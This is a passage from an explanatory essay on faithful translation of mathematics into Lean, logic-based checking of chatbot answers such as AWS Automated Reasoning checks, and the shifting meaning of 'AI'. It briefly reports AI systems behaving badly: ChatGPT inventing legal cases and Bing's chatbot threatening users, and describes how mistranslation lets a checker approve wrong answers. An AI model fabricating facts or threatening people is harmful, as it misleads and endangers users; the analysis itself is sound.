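has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to x₉. It sets r = 1/(m + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This identity is true of every number, so the only difficulty is whether r exists. A smaller case shows how it might not. If the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. There is no n without a solution, so m and r do not exist.

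Lean can still accept a translation of this passage. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. m then becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the identity. Bastounis and colleagues call this a mistranslation because the text refers to a number that does not exist. They think a faithful translator should decline to translate it.

To know when to decline, the translator must determine whether m exists. This can be extremely hard, because polynomials can encode programs. For every program there is a polynomial with nine unknowns that has a solution for n exactly when the program halts on input n. Then m exists if and only if the program runs forever on at least one input.

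This is harder than the halting problem. An oracle for the halting problem could tell whether any given program halts on any given input. Someone could ask it about inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find an input on which the program runs forever, if there is one. If there is none, the questions would never end. The theorem shows that no other method works for every polynomial either, even with the oracle. Definitions with more alternations of "for every" and "there is" are harder still, without limit. This is why the paper describes faithful translation as "harder than any computational problem".

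The theorem assumes a translator that, for every text in an infinite family, gives either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none exists. It does not apply to a translator that sometimes replies "I can't tell", just as Rice's theorem does not apply to verification tools that can do the same. A translator could also avoid the problem by translating the remark as "if m exists, then …", which leaves open whether m exists. Bastounis and colleagues might reply that the textbook contains no such "if", but a careful human translator would probably add one, since mathematicians have no general method for deciding whether m exists either. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect translator but does not show how often a good one will be wrong about ordinary texts.

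Actual failures have been much more basic. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Lean users soon disputed this, in comments that Bastounis and colleagues quote. Meta reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. In algebraic geometry, Brian Nugent found that the system had proved what was already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. Meta had tested whether the translations were faithful, but mostly by using other AI systems.

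Some projects make it easier for people to find such errors. In November Axiom translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* explains that a permanent tag links every Lean declaration to its source text, so a reader can compare the two passage by passage. Google DeepMind encourages users to report and correct misstatements in *Formal Conjectures*, its collection of open problems stated in Lean. Such checking matters most for open problems, since nobody has yet tested the definitions in a complete proof.

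### Company policies as formulas

Businesses face the same translation problem when they use logic to check a chatbot. For example, a language model might draft an answer to an employee's question about expenses, and a second program would check the answer against the company's policy. AWS's *What is Automated Reasoning?* describes one such program, Automated Reasoning checks, which is part of the Bedrock Guardrails set of controls for AI applications. The program reports whether the claims in an answer follow from the policy, contradict it or need more information, and the application can then revise or withhold the answer.

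Suppose the policy is "When travelling, staff may claim a meal costing up to $60, without alcohol." A check of this kind could work as follows:

1. Someone, or a language model, turns the policy into a formula: claimable ↔ (travelling ∧ cost ≤ 60 ∧ ¬alcohol), where ↔ means "exactly when".
2. An employee writes, "I'm at a conference and dinner was $45. Can I claim it?" The chatbot drafts the answer "Yes."
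3. A language model translates the exchange into facts (travelling is true, cost = 45) and a claim (claimable is true).
4. A solver determines whether the claim can be true given the policy and the facts, and whether it can be false.

The claim follows from the policy if it can be true but not false, and contradicts the policy if it can be false but not true. Here it can be either because the employee didn't mention alcohol, so the chatbot should ask about it. "Yes" would follow if the employee drank only water, but would contradict the policy if the dinner cost $80. If the claim can be neither true nor false, the policy and the facts contradict each other, and someone needs to correct them.

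Solvers reliably do the kind of logic in step 4. Steps 1 and 3 are translations, and a mistake in either can produce a valid proof of a wrong answer. If the employee wrote "55 pounds" and the model recorded 55 dollars, the solver would approve a claim that is over the limit. As AWS accurately explains, the guarantee is that the result follows from the rules and inputs being checked. The result does not follow directly from the employee's message or the policy document.

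This kind of mistake is also harder to notice than a misstated theorem. A false theorem has no proof, so the prover gets stuck and someone may look for the reason. But the solver returns a verdict on the expense claim whether or not the translation is right.

Solvers can help people find ambiguities in the policy itself. Suppose it also contains the sentence "A manager may approve exceptions." This could mean that a manager can waive only the $60 limit or can approve anything. Someone can write both versions as formulas and use the solver to find a case that one allows and the other forbids, such as a $45 dinner with wine that a manager has approved. The solver cannot determine which version the company intended, but the example gives the finance department a concrete question to answer.

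An accuracy figure for a product like this mostly measures how well it has translated in the past, and doesn't guarantee future results. A single percentage can also mislead. If 50 of 1,000 draft answers are wrong, a check that approves all 1,000 is 95% accurate but catches no errors. A buyer needs to know how many of the 50 wrong answers the check approved, how many correct ones it rejected, and how often it asked for more information. The results will also depend on the policy, since dollar limits are easier to translate than exceptions to exceptions.

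Research on access rules suggests how often step 1 might fail. AutoCedar failed to match the reference policy in about one task in nine, even with a verifier checking each draft. The researchers could measure this because they had a correct formal policy to compare with, which a company formalising its expense rules for the first time does not have.

Some rules have no exact translation. If the policy is "Meals should be reasonable", a translator can have a manager judge whether each meal is reasonable and enter the answer as an input. This preserves the meaning but leaves the solver with little to decide. Replacing "reasonable" with "at most $60" lets the solver check every claim, but it also changes the policy. An employee who pays $70 for the cheapest dinner at an airport could then receive a formally verified refusal that the original rule did not require.

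## How the meaning of "AI" changed from the 1950s to 2026

An expense checker of this kind uses both a language model and a solver, but many people would now call only the language model AI. In 1956, the new field's leading example was a program that proved theorems in logic. The name has since shifted from automated reasoning to machine learning, and researchers in both fields have dropped it when it hurt their chances of funding.

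### A name for a summer workshop

John McCarthy, then a new assistant professor at Dartmouth College, introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). The plan was for ten people to spend two months studying the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The list of topics included the suggestion that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules of reasoning, and the question of how to arrange artificial neurons so that they form concepts. Two of the four proposers had already worked on such networks. Marvin Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve cells, and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM had used computers to test theories about them.

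The new name had rivals, including "cybernetics", the study of how machines and living things steer towards goals, and "Mechanization of Thought Processes", the title of a British symposium in 1958. The historian Thomas Haigh has traced the history of the AI name in a series of five columns. The first, *Conjoined Twins* in Communications of the ACM, describes AI as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to connect their work with lofty goals and win support. Their claim was also narrower than that of Edmund Berkeley's earlier popular book *Giant Brains*, which treated every computer as a thinking machine. The AI researchers counted only tasks that were hard to program.

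Herbert Simon told his students that he and Allen Newell had invented "a thinking machine" over Christmas, though at that point they had only worked through the program on paper. The program, the Logic Theorist, treated a proof as a path through a branching tree of possible steps and used rules of thumb to drop branches that looked unpromising. Simon believed that a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem, but not when it solved a differential equation numerically or processed a payroll. By this standard, AI included logical deduction but not numerical calculation. A language model would then be an odd candidate for the name, since running one consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers.

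### Symbolic work takes over the name

Newell, Simon, Minsky and McCarthy all came to favour symbolic methods. They founded the leading AI laboratories, at MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon University, and were four of the first 11 people to win the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. By one account, the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, outspent all other funders of AI combined in the 1960s. MIT and Stanford received most of the money, according to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM.

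Neural networks were at first just as prominent. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the Perceptron, which passed signals from a 400-pixel camera through 512 adjustable weights and learned to recognise images. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer of weights can recognise only a limited range of patterns. Adding layers removes this limit, but a practical way to train the extra weights became widely known only in 1986. By then AI textbooks had stopped covering neural networks. Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences in her 1983 textbook, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. People who worked on networks were mostly in engineering or psychology departments and called their subject pattern recognition or machine learning.

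Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, used citations to measure the rivalry between neural-network research and symbolic AI. They collected 106,278 publications that use terms from neural-network research and 65,522 that use terms from symbolic AI, and compared how many in each group were cited at different times. Symbolic work led from the early 1960s, and neural networks were clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s. They also took the 100 authors cited most often in publications about "artificial intelligence" and linked those who appear together in the same reference lists. These authors fell into two groups, with McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon in one and the later pioneers of deep learning in the other.

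These figures show that neural network research overtook symbolic research in citations long before "AI" came to mean neural networks. They are less informative about automated reasoning, because the search terms for symbolic work include "expert system", "theorem prover" and the programming language Lisp, but not "satisfiability", "model checking" or "proof assistant". Much of the research on solvers and verification therefore appears in neither group, although it was growing while the older symbolic AI declined.

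### Boom, winter and new names

Many histories describe a first "AI winter" from 1974 to 1980, after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led to funding cuts in Britain. Haigh doubts that it was widespread. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery had 1,241 members when the report came out in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. The best-known laboratories may have had a harder time, and their members wrote most of the memoirs.

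Even during the AI boom of the 1980s, before it collapsed, promoters often preferred the term "expert systems" because it was less controversial than "artificial intelligence". The computer maker DEC used one such system, XCON, to turn customers' orders into manufacturing plans. XCON started with 480 rules, and DEC said that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied, and governments in the United States and Europe funded the field, partly out of fear of a Japanese computing project.

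At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale warned that if AI failed to deliver what had been promised, funding might disappear and then "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." Much of this came true within a few years. Companies that had bought expert systems, software meant to automate expertise, found that they needed new experts to maintain them. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. By 2010, references to artificial intelligence in Google's collection of English texts had fallen to less than a third of their peak.

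The rules often survived. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that the software industry of the 1990s sold the same basic idea under the name "business logic". In 1994 Haigh, then a student at the University of Manchester, interviewed the university's AI group. One member was so committed to formal logic that he thought AI should stand for "automated inference".

### Theorem proving without the name

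By then, automated reasoning had largely become a separate field from AI. Later theorem provers were far more capable than the Logic Theorist, but their designers did not present them as AI or claim that they imitated human thought. The field had its own journal, the *Journal of Automated Reasoning*, and conferences including CADE (the Conference on Automated Deduction) and IJCAR (the International Joint Conference on Automated Reasoning). At these conferences, a proof that a method was complete could matter more than any resemblance to human thought.

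Their industrial customers had little reason to care about the AI name either. Chip makers wanted to avoid another Pentium bug, and Airbus wanted flight software without run-time errors. Searching billions of circuit states also did not fit the usual picture of AI as programming computers to do what people do well, because people do it badly. The developers of the proof assistant ACL2 made industrial success a goal from the start, and *A Report of ARCADE 2017* (Reger and Traytel, 2017) records a speaker's observation that ACL2's users cared more about usability and speed than about completeness.

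The separation of automated reasoning from AI affected which field got credit. By Haigh's count, no Turing Award went to work in AI between 1995 and 2010. But the 2007 award went to three inventors of model checking, and someone who classed all automated reasoning as AI could have counted it.

### Neural networks come back as machine learning

Researchers whose systems learned from data also avoided the AI label during the winter. ARPA had funded speech recognition as AI in the 1970s, but IBM did not consider its own speech group's work to be AI. That group, directed by Fred Jelinek, replaced hand-written grammar with statistics about which word tends to follow which.

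Neural-network researchers built their own conference, now called NeurIPS, which by the 2010s was much larger than AAAI's annual meeting. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference, invited machine-learning specialists to help select its papers, but few were interested.

In October 2012, Geoffrey Hinton's group presented AlexNet, a neural network that had won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The French article *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) quotes a computer-vision researcher's account of the presentation. According to the researcher, the established teams had all been stuck at an error rate of about 27%, and Hinton's group beat them by ten points. When someone asked Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the method, whether AlexNet was fundamentally different from the networks he had invented in the 1980s, he answered that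 it was exactly the same. The main changes were the 1.2 million labelled images and the graphics processors that made training on them practical.

### The view from automated reasoning in 2017

Five years later, Maria Paola Bonacina observed in *Automated Reasoning for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that people now treated machine learning as almost a synonym for AI. Bonacina, who had written the newsletter article objecting when the ACM moved automated reasoning out of AI, thought her colleagues in automated reasoning were partly responsible. Some had avoided the AI label because it was unpopular, and others because they were wary of grand claims. They also tended to present their work as a second choice, to try when machine learning was not accurate or safe enough. She warned that keeping their distance from AI would not protect them, because a public backlash against it would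 probably hurt automated reasoning anyway.

Josef Urban, who combined theorem provers with machine learning, complained angrily in *AI at CADE/IJCAR* (2017) that reviewers at those conferences dismissed learning methods as "tuning" and "black magic". One of his systems had won a 2013 contest for provers by 77%, the largest margin in any part of that contest since 2000. The next year, IJCAR rejected the paper about it, along with one on a method that had improved another prover by 25%. Urban contrasted the small circle of reviewers with the six thousand people who attended the main neural-network conference.

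This account comes from an author whose papers had been rejected, and it gives only his side. But other evidence from the same year supports part of it. The workshop that accepted his text drew 45 people, half the attendance of CADE itself. Stephan Schulz showed there that his prover E had gained only modestly from better logical rules and programming, and most from better rules of thumb for steering the search, which is where learning could help. Another participant attributed machine learning's "cheap successes" mostly to better hardware, software, data and education, with little conceptual progress. That was a fair description of AlexNet, but it was no reason to expect the successes to stop.

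Urban was too pessimistic about hand-built solvers in one respect. He writes that he had wanted to scream when he heard that SMT was a major challenge for the field, because it meant building specialised solvers for about ten theories. Five years after his paper, AWS was running a billion solver queries a day. When a reviewer objected, Urban had replied that such solvers were useful tools but could not scale to the whole of mathematics.

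Events in mathematics have supported Urban's view. In 2017, he asked how many colleagues believed that hand-designed solvers could prove Fermat's Last Theorem within 100 years on that year's hardware. Nine years later, language-model agents wrote a formal proof. They followed a published argument and ran on newer hardware, so their success does not show that hand-designed solvers could never have done it. But they combined learning with deduction, as Urban had long recommended, and a conventional kernel checked their work. The machine learning and automated reasoning communities had already moved closer by then. *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (Blaauwbroek, Cerna and colleagues, 2024), a survey that Urban co-wrote, describes the many choices a prover makes during its search as an opportunity for trained predictors.

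### Why the old name came back

For several years after AlexNet, companies were more likely to advertise neural networks as "deep learning" or "big data" than as AI. Haigh finds the return of "AI" surprising because the computer industry usually renames old ideas to make them seem exciting. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, he attributes the term's return to popular culture, since "machine learning" sounds technical but everyone has met artificial intelligence in films and novels. The founders of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind were also predicting machines with general, human-like intelligence, and the old name made this sound more plausible. Haigh writes that since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, anyone at his university who mentions AI almost certainly means generative models.

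Marketing is probably part of the explanation, but these systems also came closer to the goals that McCarthy and colleagues set in 1955, which were to build machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems reserved for people and improve themselves. A spam filter does very little of this, while a current language model writes essays and proofs and helps to develop its successors. Haigh thinks that language models only fake intelligence, and he reports that ChatGPT failed six altered versions of a well-known probability puzzle. His history of the name does not depend on those tests, which predate the mathematical results of 2026 and are weak evidence about current models.

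The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested that "applied statistics" would have been a better name for AI from the start. That name fits most of what people now call AI, but not the Logic Theorist or XCON, which didn't use statistics. The machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan described the reversal more accurately in 2018, when he said that the research agenda of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had come to dominate under McCarthy's terminology.

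### How much the "AI effect" explains

A common explanation for such changes is the AI effect. Once a machine can do a task, people stop regarding the task as a sign of intelligence, and it no longer counts as AI. Larry Tesler, a computer scientist at Xerox, put it as "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." If AI means programming what existing methods cannot do, it loses territory with every advance. The idea fits some of the history and fails badly on the rest:

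| Technique | What happened to the name | Does the AI effect explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and route planning | Programs became very good at them, and people decided that neither needs intelligence | Yes |
| Theorem provers | Later ones did more than the Logic Theorist but dropped the label | Partly, since most theorems were still out of reach |
| Neural networks in the 1970s | AI researchers excluded them as a failure | No |
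| Expert systems in the 1990s | Companies renamed them after sales collapsed | No |
| Neural networks since 2012 | They acquired the name as they began to succeed | No, it predicts the opposite |

Sometimes the label depended only on who did the work. In 1968 a team building a robot published A*, a method for finding the shortest route, and it became a standard example of AI. Edsger Dijkstra had earlier published a closely related method with no connection to AI, and it was never called AI. The speech-recognition programmes at ARPA and IBM are a similar case, because both were working on the same unsolved task.

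People have also changed what they require of an intelligent program. In June 2026, members of an internet history mailing list argued about whether expert systems had been "real AI". William Yeager, who had worked on an early one for chemistry at Stanford, insisted that they were at the time but agreed that they would not count now. Brian Carpenter replied that the ones he had seen were rules written by human experts, and asked whether Yeager's systems had learned anything. The Logic Theorist would not count as AI either if learning were required. Petit-Huguenin (2026), in *History of AI and Internet*, proposed calling the two families machine learning and automated reasoning, and described "AI" on its own as a marketing term for machine learning.

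The AI effect explains why some successful techniques stopped being called AI, but not why neural networks came to be called AI. Funding and reputation explain more of the change, since researchers in both automated reasoning and machine learning used the label when it attracted money and avoided it when it put sponsors off.

### Attempts to reclaim the label

The label "AI" attracts money again, so people who work on automated reasoning have a reason to want it back. *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic* (Cook, 2025), an opinion piece in *Fortune*, calls automated reasoning a "branch of AI". Byron Cook is a vice president at AWS, and the article recommends AWS's Automated Reasoning checks to business readers planning their AI spending. In 1990, a company selling a product based on logical rules might have removed the word "AI" from its brochure, also to help sales.

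Cook's claim is historically correct, since theorem proving was part of AI from the beginning. He is less exact about what the techniques can do. He equates automated reasoning with symbolic AI, which also includes expert systems built on doubtful rules of thumb. He also writes that Amazon's product separates true statements from untrue ones, but its guarantee covers only what follows from the customer's formalised rules. He does set limits, since he would be dubious of axioms for what makes a poem good and would question any tool claiming to prove that a home furnace will not break.

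Symbolic methods have kept more support among AI researchers than public usage of "AI" suggests. In 2025 AAAI asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. The vast majority said no, and most thought a large amount of symbolic AI would be necessary, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* The choice of respondents may have affected the result, because symbolic AI had long dominated AAAI and many neural-network specialists had gone elsewhere. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, told *Nature*, which first published the article, that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element was "probably a mistake".

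The members gave their opinions before the mathematical results of 2026. Claude has since written Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, of the Riemann hypothesis, and independent checkers accepted both. OpenAI's model produced hundreds of research papers. Anyone who voted no because they believed neural networks cannot sustain a long argument would have to reconsider. The survey question is still open, partly because human intelligence covers much more than mathematics. The meaning of "neural networks alone" is also unclear now. Scientific American counts programming languages such as Python as symbolic, so a language model that writes and runs a program, or sends its proof to Lean, already combines neural and symbolic methods.

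## How the word "AI" affects public understanding

When Claude writes a proof and Lean checks it, someone who calls both programs AI can easily lose track of which one did what. A reader may then credit the language model with the certainty that the checker provides, distrust a solver because a chatbot made mistakes, or assume that a figure about chatbots applies to the whole field. News coverage of the Riemann hypothesis proof contains a clear example of misplaced credit. The evidence for the other mistakes is weaker.

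### Crediting the model with the checker's certainty

The example comes from the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), published on the day Levent Alpöge announced the proof. The table lists the article's main statements about the proof and the part of the work each describes.

| Statement in the article | What it describes |
|---|---|
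| Alpöge found the proof with Claude's help | The search for a proof, by a person and a language model |
| Lean "allows people to program proofs of mathematical theorems" | The language in which the proof is written |
| "Claude followed that code and said the proof is true" | The check, which Lean's kernel and other checkers carried out |
| "the computer is extraordinarily picky" | The same check, with no program named |
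| The mathematician Alex Kontorovich does not understand the proof yet | Work that human readers still have to do |

The article's statement that Claude followed the code is a paraphrase of Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University. In the quotation that follows, he credits "the computer", so the mistake may be the reporter's. The article never mentions that Lean checks proofs, so Claude is the only program in the story that a reader could credit with the checking.

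A reader who takes the sentence literally would think that Claude wrote 17 million lines, read them back and declared them correct. That would be weak evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, and the sentence also suggests that asking a chatbot is a good way to check an argument. Other writers avoided this problem in a sentence or two. In *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Yates (2026) explains that Lean's check is far stricter than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) credits independent mathematicians who ran several Lean proof checkers.

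However, the mistaken sentence names Claude and doesn't contain the word "AI". A reporter who had never heard the term could have made the same mistake just by not knowing what Lean does.

Headlines were mostly about who found the proof. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) credits AI, Williams credits a mathematician, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) credits a chatbot. All three are defensible, since Alpöge and Claude worked together, but none gives a reason to believe the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson separated the question of who found the proof from whether it was correct in a blog post that Torres summarises. His title jokingly credits "the stochastic parrots", a name critics use for language models, but he expected the proof to stand because of the Lean certificate.

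A picture caption in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) confuses two versions of the proof. It gives the length as 17 million lines of code, "or 250,000 pages", but the code is the Lean version and the page count is for the unpublished prose version, which no kernel can check.

In 2023, the lawyer Steven Schwartz filed a legal brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the opposing lawyers questioned them, he asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions, and it invented those too. In Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh blames the name "AI" for such misunderstandings. He argues that computers in science fiction are usually rational and factual, so users expected ChatGPT to look up the answer in a trusted source. At the time, it did not search the web. But Schwartz told the judge that he had taken ChatGPT for a kind of super search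 engine, and people could make that mistake about a chatbot under any name.

### Holding a chatbot's mistakes against logical tools

Other Riemann coverage gave the checkers too little weight. The Straits Times published an AFP article at 20:00 UTC on the day of the announcement. The article explains that Lean lets a computer check an argument, but describes the claim as not independently verified. According to Sutherland's log, Lean's official kernel had accepted every module nearly two hours earlier. *Anthropic's Claude AI Credited With Cracking A 166-Year-Old Mathematical Prize Problem* (Scott, 2026), published the next day, does not mention Lean at all and says that independent mathematicians still had to verify the work. Anyone who read only that article would have seen an AI company's employee vouching for the company's chatbot, and would have had good reason to be sceptical.

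This is a weak example of people distrusting logic because of chatbots. Reporters are right to be careful with a claim this large, and AFP was correct that outside experts had not yet reviewed the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny. Forshaw reports that its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

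In 2017, Bonacina warned that a backlash against machine learning would hurt automated reasoning. The Riemann coverage does not show that this has happened. A strong example would be a company that rejected a solver's result, or banned solvers, because chatbots invent facts, and nothing in the coverage comes close to that.

### Taking figures for one technique as figures for all

Two surveys of American adults show how much a figure for "AI use" depends on which products it includes. In late 2024 Gallup and the organisation Telescope asked almost 4,000 people about six kinds of product with AI features, including navigation apps, streaming services and online shopping. In the previous week, 99% had used at least one of them, though 64% did not realise they were using AI. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 34% had ever used ChatGPT. Someone who took the 99% figure to refer to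 chatbots would have greatly overestimated how many Americans used them at the time, though chatbot use has grown since.

The Gallup figure also mixes the families. Navigation apps find routes with search methods that come from symbolic AI or closely resemble it, while streaming services choose recommendations with machine learning. Neither figure measures how many people depend on a solver. Most people who do, such as AWS customers whose access rules a solver checks, probably never see one.

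The label "AI" can also distort investment figures. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups that were classed as AI companies. In about 40% of them, it found no evidence that AI was material to what they offered. Other people had often applied the label, so the start-ups had not necessarily misled anyone. But a total for "investment in AI" based on such a list would include a great deal of investment in ordinary software.

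Electricity figures can mislead in the same way. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. The total includes email, video and every other data-centre service, so it is too high as a figure for AI. It also doesn't show how much electricity a particular technique uses, which varies enormously even within automated reasoning, as the Robbins and Pythagorean triples proofs show.

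### What experiments and surveys have measured

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested how the name given to an automated decision-making system affects people's views of it in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* In two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, different people read about the same kind of system under different names, including "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The name affected both how they perceived the system, such as how complex they thought it was, and how they evaluated it, such as how much they trusted it. Langer and colleagues warn that companies could choose a name strategically, and that studies may get different results just because they use different names.

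Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) found that the term "artificial intelligence" can put customers off. In one experiment, two groups read the same description of a smart television, except that one version included the term. The people who saw it were less willing to buy the television. The effect was larger for products people consider risky, such as medical devices. Investors seem to react differently, since MMC Ventures found that start-ups with the AI label attracted 15 to 50% more funding.

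These experiments show that a name can change attitudes, but not which name gives people a more accurate view. The participants judged descriptions, so their trust cannot be compared with a track record. The experiments also do not show whether a different name would change anyone's support for a law, or whether people who know a product contains a solver would trust it more than a chatbot.

Surveys suggest that people's views of AI depend heavily on what it is used for. When Pew asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025 about the growing use of AI in daily life, 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned. Yet 74% thought AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather. Answers to the general question are therefore a poor guide to people's views of any particular system, and a politician who cited the 50% to support a rule about weather models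 would be misusing it.

People are also much more aware of some uses of AI than others. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in Britain for a report published in 2025. Of these, 93% had heard of driverless cars, but only 18% had heard of AI being used to assess welfare claims. None of these surveys included questions about proof assistants or solvers, so they cannot show whether the public has an opinion of automated reasoning.

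### Selling ordinary software and human labour as AI

Some companies have used the label "AI" to describe technology they did not have. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. It found that Delphia had claimed from 2019 to 2023 to use AI and machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments, but did not have those capabilities. It also found that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

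In other cases, people did work that companies credited to AI. Presto Automation sold a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants and claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers. The SEC found in January 2025 that the vast majority of orders had needed human help. A few months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that the rate of automation was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere completed the purchases by hand.

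DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the Federal Trade Commission, the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the product's limits.

In each of these cases, the regulators compared a specific claim, such as "no human takes the order", with what the company did, so they did not need to settle what counts as AI. Delphia's claim would still have been false if it had mentioned only machine learning, so a ban on the word "AI" would not have prevented it. The word may still have made such claims more persuasive, because few customers or investors know what an AI product should contain.

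### The case for dropping the word

The Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown University's law school announced in 2022 that it would stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in its own work. In *Artifice and Intelligence*, its director, Emily Tucker, wrote that staff would instead describe each technology as specifically as possible and point out where secrecy prevented them from understanding it. They would also name the companies responsible and attribute actions to the people who build and use a technology, never to the technology itself.

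These rules would have corrected the AP report by requiring the writer to explain that volunteers ran Lean's kernel and several other checkers on code that Alpöge had produced with Anthropic's language model. The last rule causes trouble, though, because by Alpöge's account Claude had the decisive idea, and crediting only people would hide the most surprising fact about the proof.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argues in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI* (2023) that both sides of the debate over whether AI is good or dangerous usually take for granted that it is a single thing. She thinks this assumption helps attract investment in the technologies called AI, and that even critics reinforce it when they warn about what "AI" will do. She accepts that the technologies exist, but wants critics to examine where particular systems operate, whose interests they serve and what effects they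 have.

Haigh is similarly suspicious of warnings of catastrophe. He argues that if companies had kept the name "deep learning", people told that large language models will kill us all would ask "how, exactly?" Because companies say "AI" instead, people who have seen *The Terminator* can fill in the story themselves. This helps explain why some warnings persuade people, but it does not show that the warnings are wrong. A dangerous system would be just as dangerous under another name, and people can ask "how, exactly?" about AI too.

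### The case for finer words

Other critics would keep the word but use it less. Dahlgren's *AI is not AI is not AI* quotes a thought experiment from *AI Snake Oil*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In it, people have only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, trucks and spacecraft. They argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. After an advance in rocketry, customers ask their local dealer when the faster vehicles will arrive.

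Something similar could happen after the Riemann proof. Euronews reports that some people wonder whether it marks the beginning of superintelligence. The proof is strong evidence of Claude's mathematical ability. But the proof checker's kernel rejected every invalid proof before anyone had to rely on it, and nothing screens the same model's answers about a medicine in this way. Readers need separate words for the model and the checker to see why the proof's certainty doesn't extend to the medical answer.

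Dahlgren suggests distinguishing generative, predictive and conversational AI, or distinguishing language models from agents trained by reinforcement learning. These distinctions help with some questions, but they mostly separate kinds of machine learning. A solver or a proof assistant has no obvious place in either list, so people who adopted this vocabulary could still believe that Claude had checked its own proof.

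Better words may not change how people think. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) makes this argument about terms such as "learning", "memory" and "trust". It is reasonable to call training "learning", because the model's weights change. But a manager who hears that a deployed model is "learning" from its users may expect it to improve with experience as a new employee would, even though its weights no longer change. The paper proposes replacements for 37 terms, but warns that people will repeat the same errors in new words unless they also give up the underlying assumptions.

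Lasser-Chere and colleagues' main example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which professed love for a journalist and threatened users in February 2023. Microsoft wrote that long conversations could make the model "confused", and it limited their length. The researchers think a more technical description would have drawn attention to other remedies, such as a separate program that detects unusual output. They acknowledge that they cannot show this, and that limiting the length made sense under either description.

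### The case for keeping the word

The simplest defence of "AI" is that it names a goal, not a method. Medicine includes both surgery and drugs, which work differently and carry different risks, but nobody proposes dropping the word. McCarthy and colleagues defined their field by what they wanted machines to do, and included both logic and artificial neurons from the start. On this view, the problem is that people use "AI" to mean chatbots, and the solution is to restore the broader meaning. Dahlgren wants more specific terms but also accepts that we need a general one for machines that simulate intelligent behaviour.

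The vehicle example supports both this defence and the case for more specific words. We have words for bicycles and trucks, but we still use "vehicle" on a sign that closes a road to all of them. People in the imaginary world have trouble because "vehicle" is the only word they have for these things.

A second argument is that the families now work together. Claude, Lean and Alpöge all contributed to the Riemann proof, and many products combine a language model with a search engine, a calculator or a solver. Dahlgren notes that Claude alone belongs in two categories, as a language model and as an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Such products would be awkward to sort into families, and "AI" is a convenient name for the whole. This is a good reason to use one name when describing what the combination can do, but not when explaining why someone should trust the result, since that depends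 on which part did the checking.

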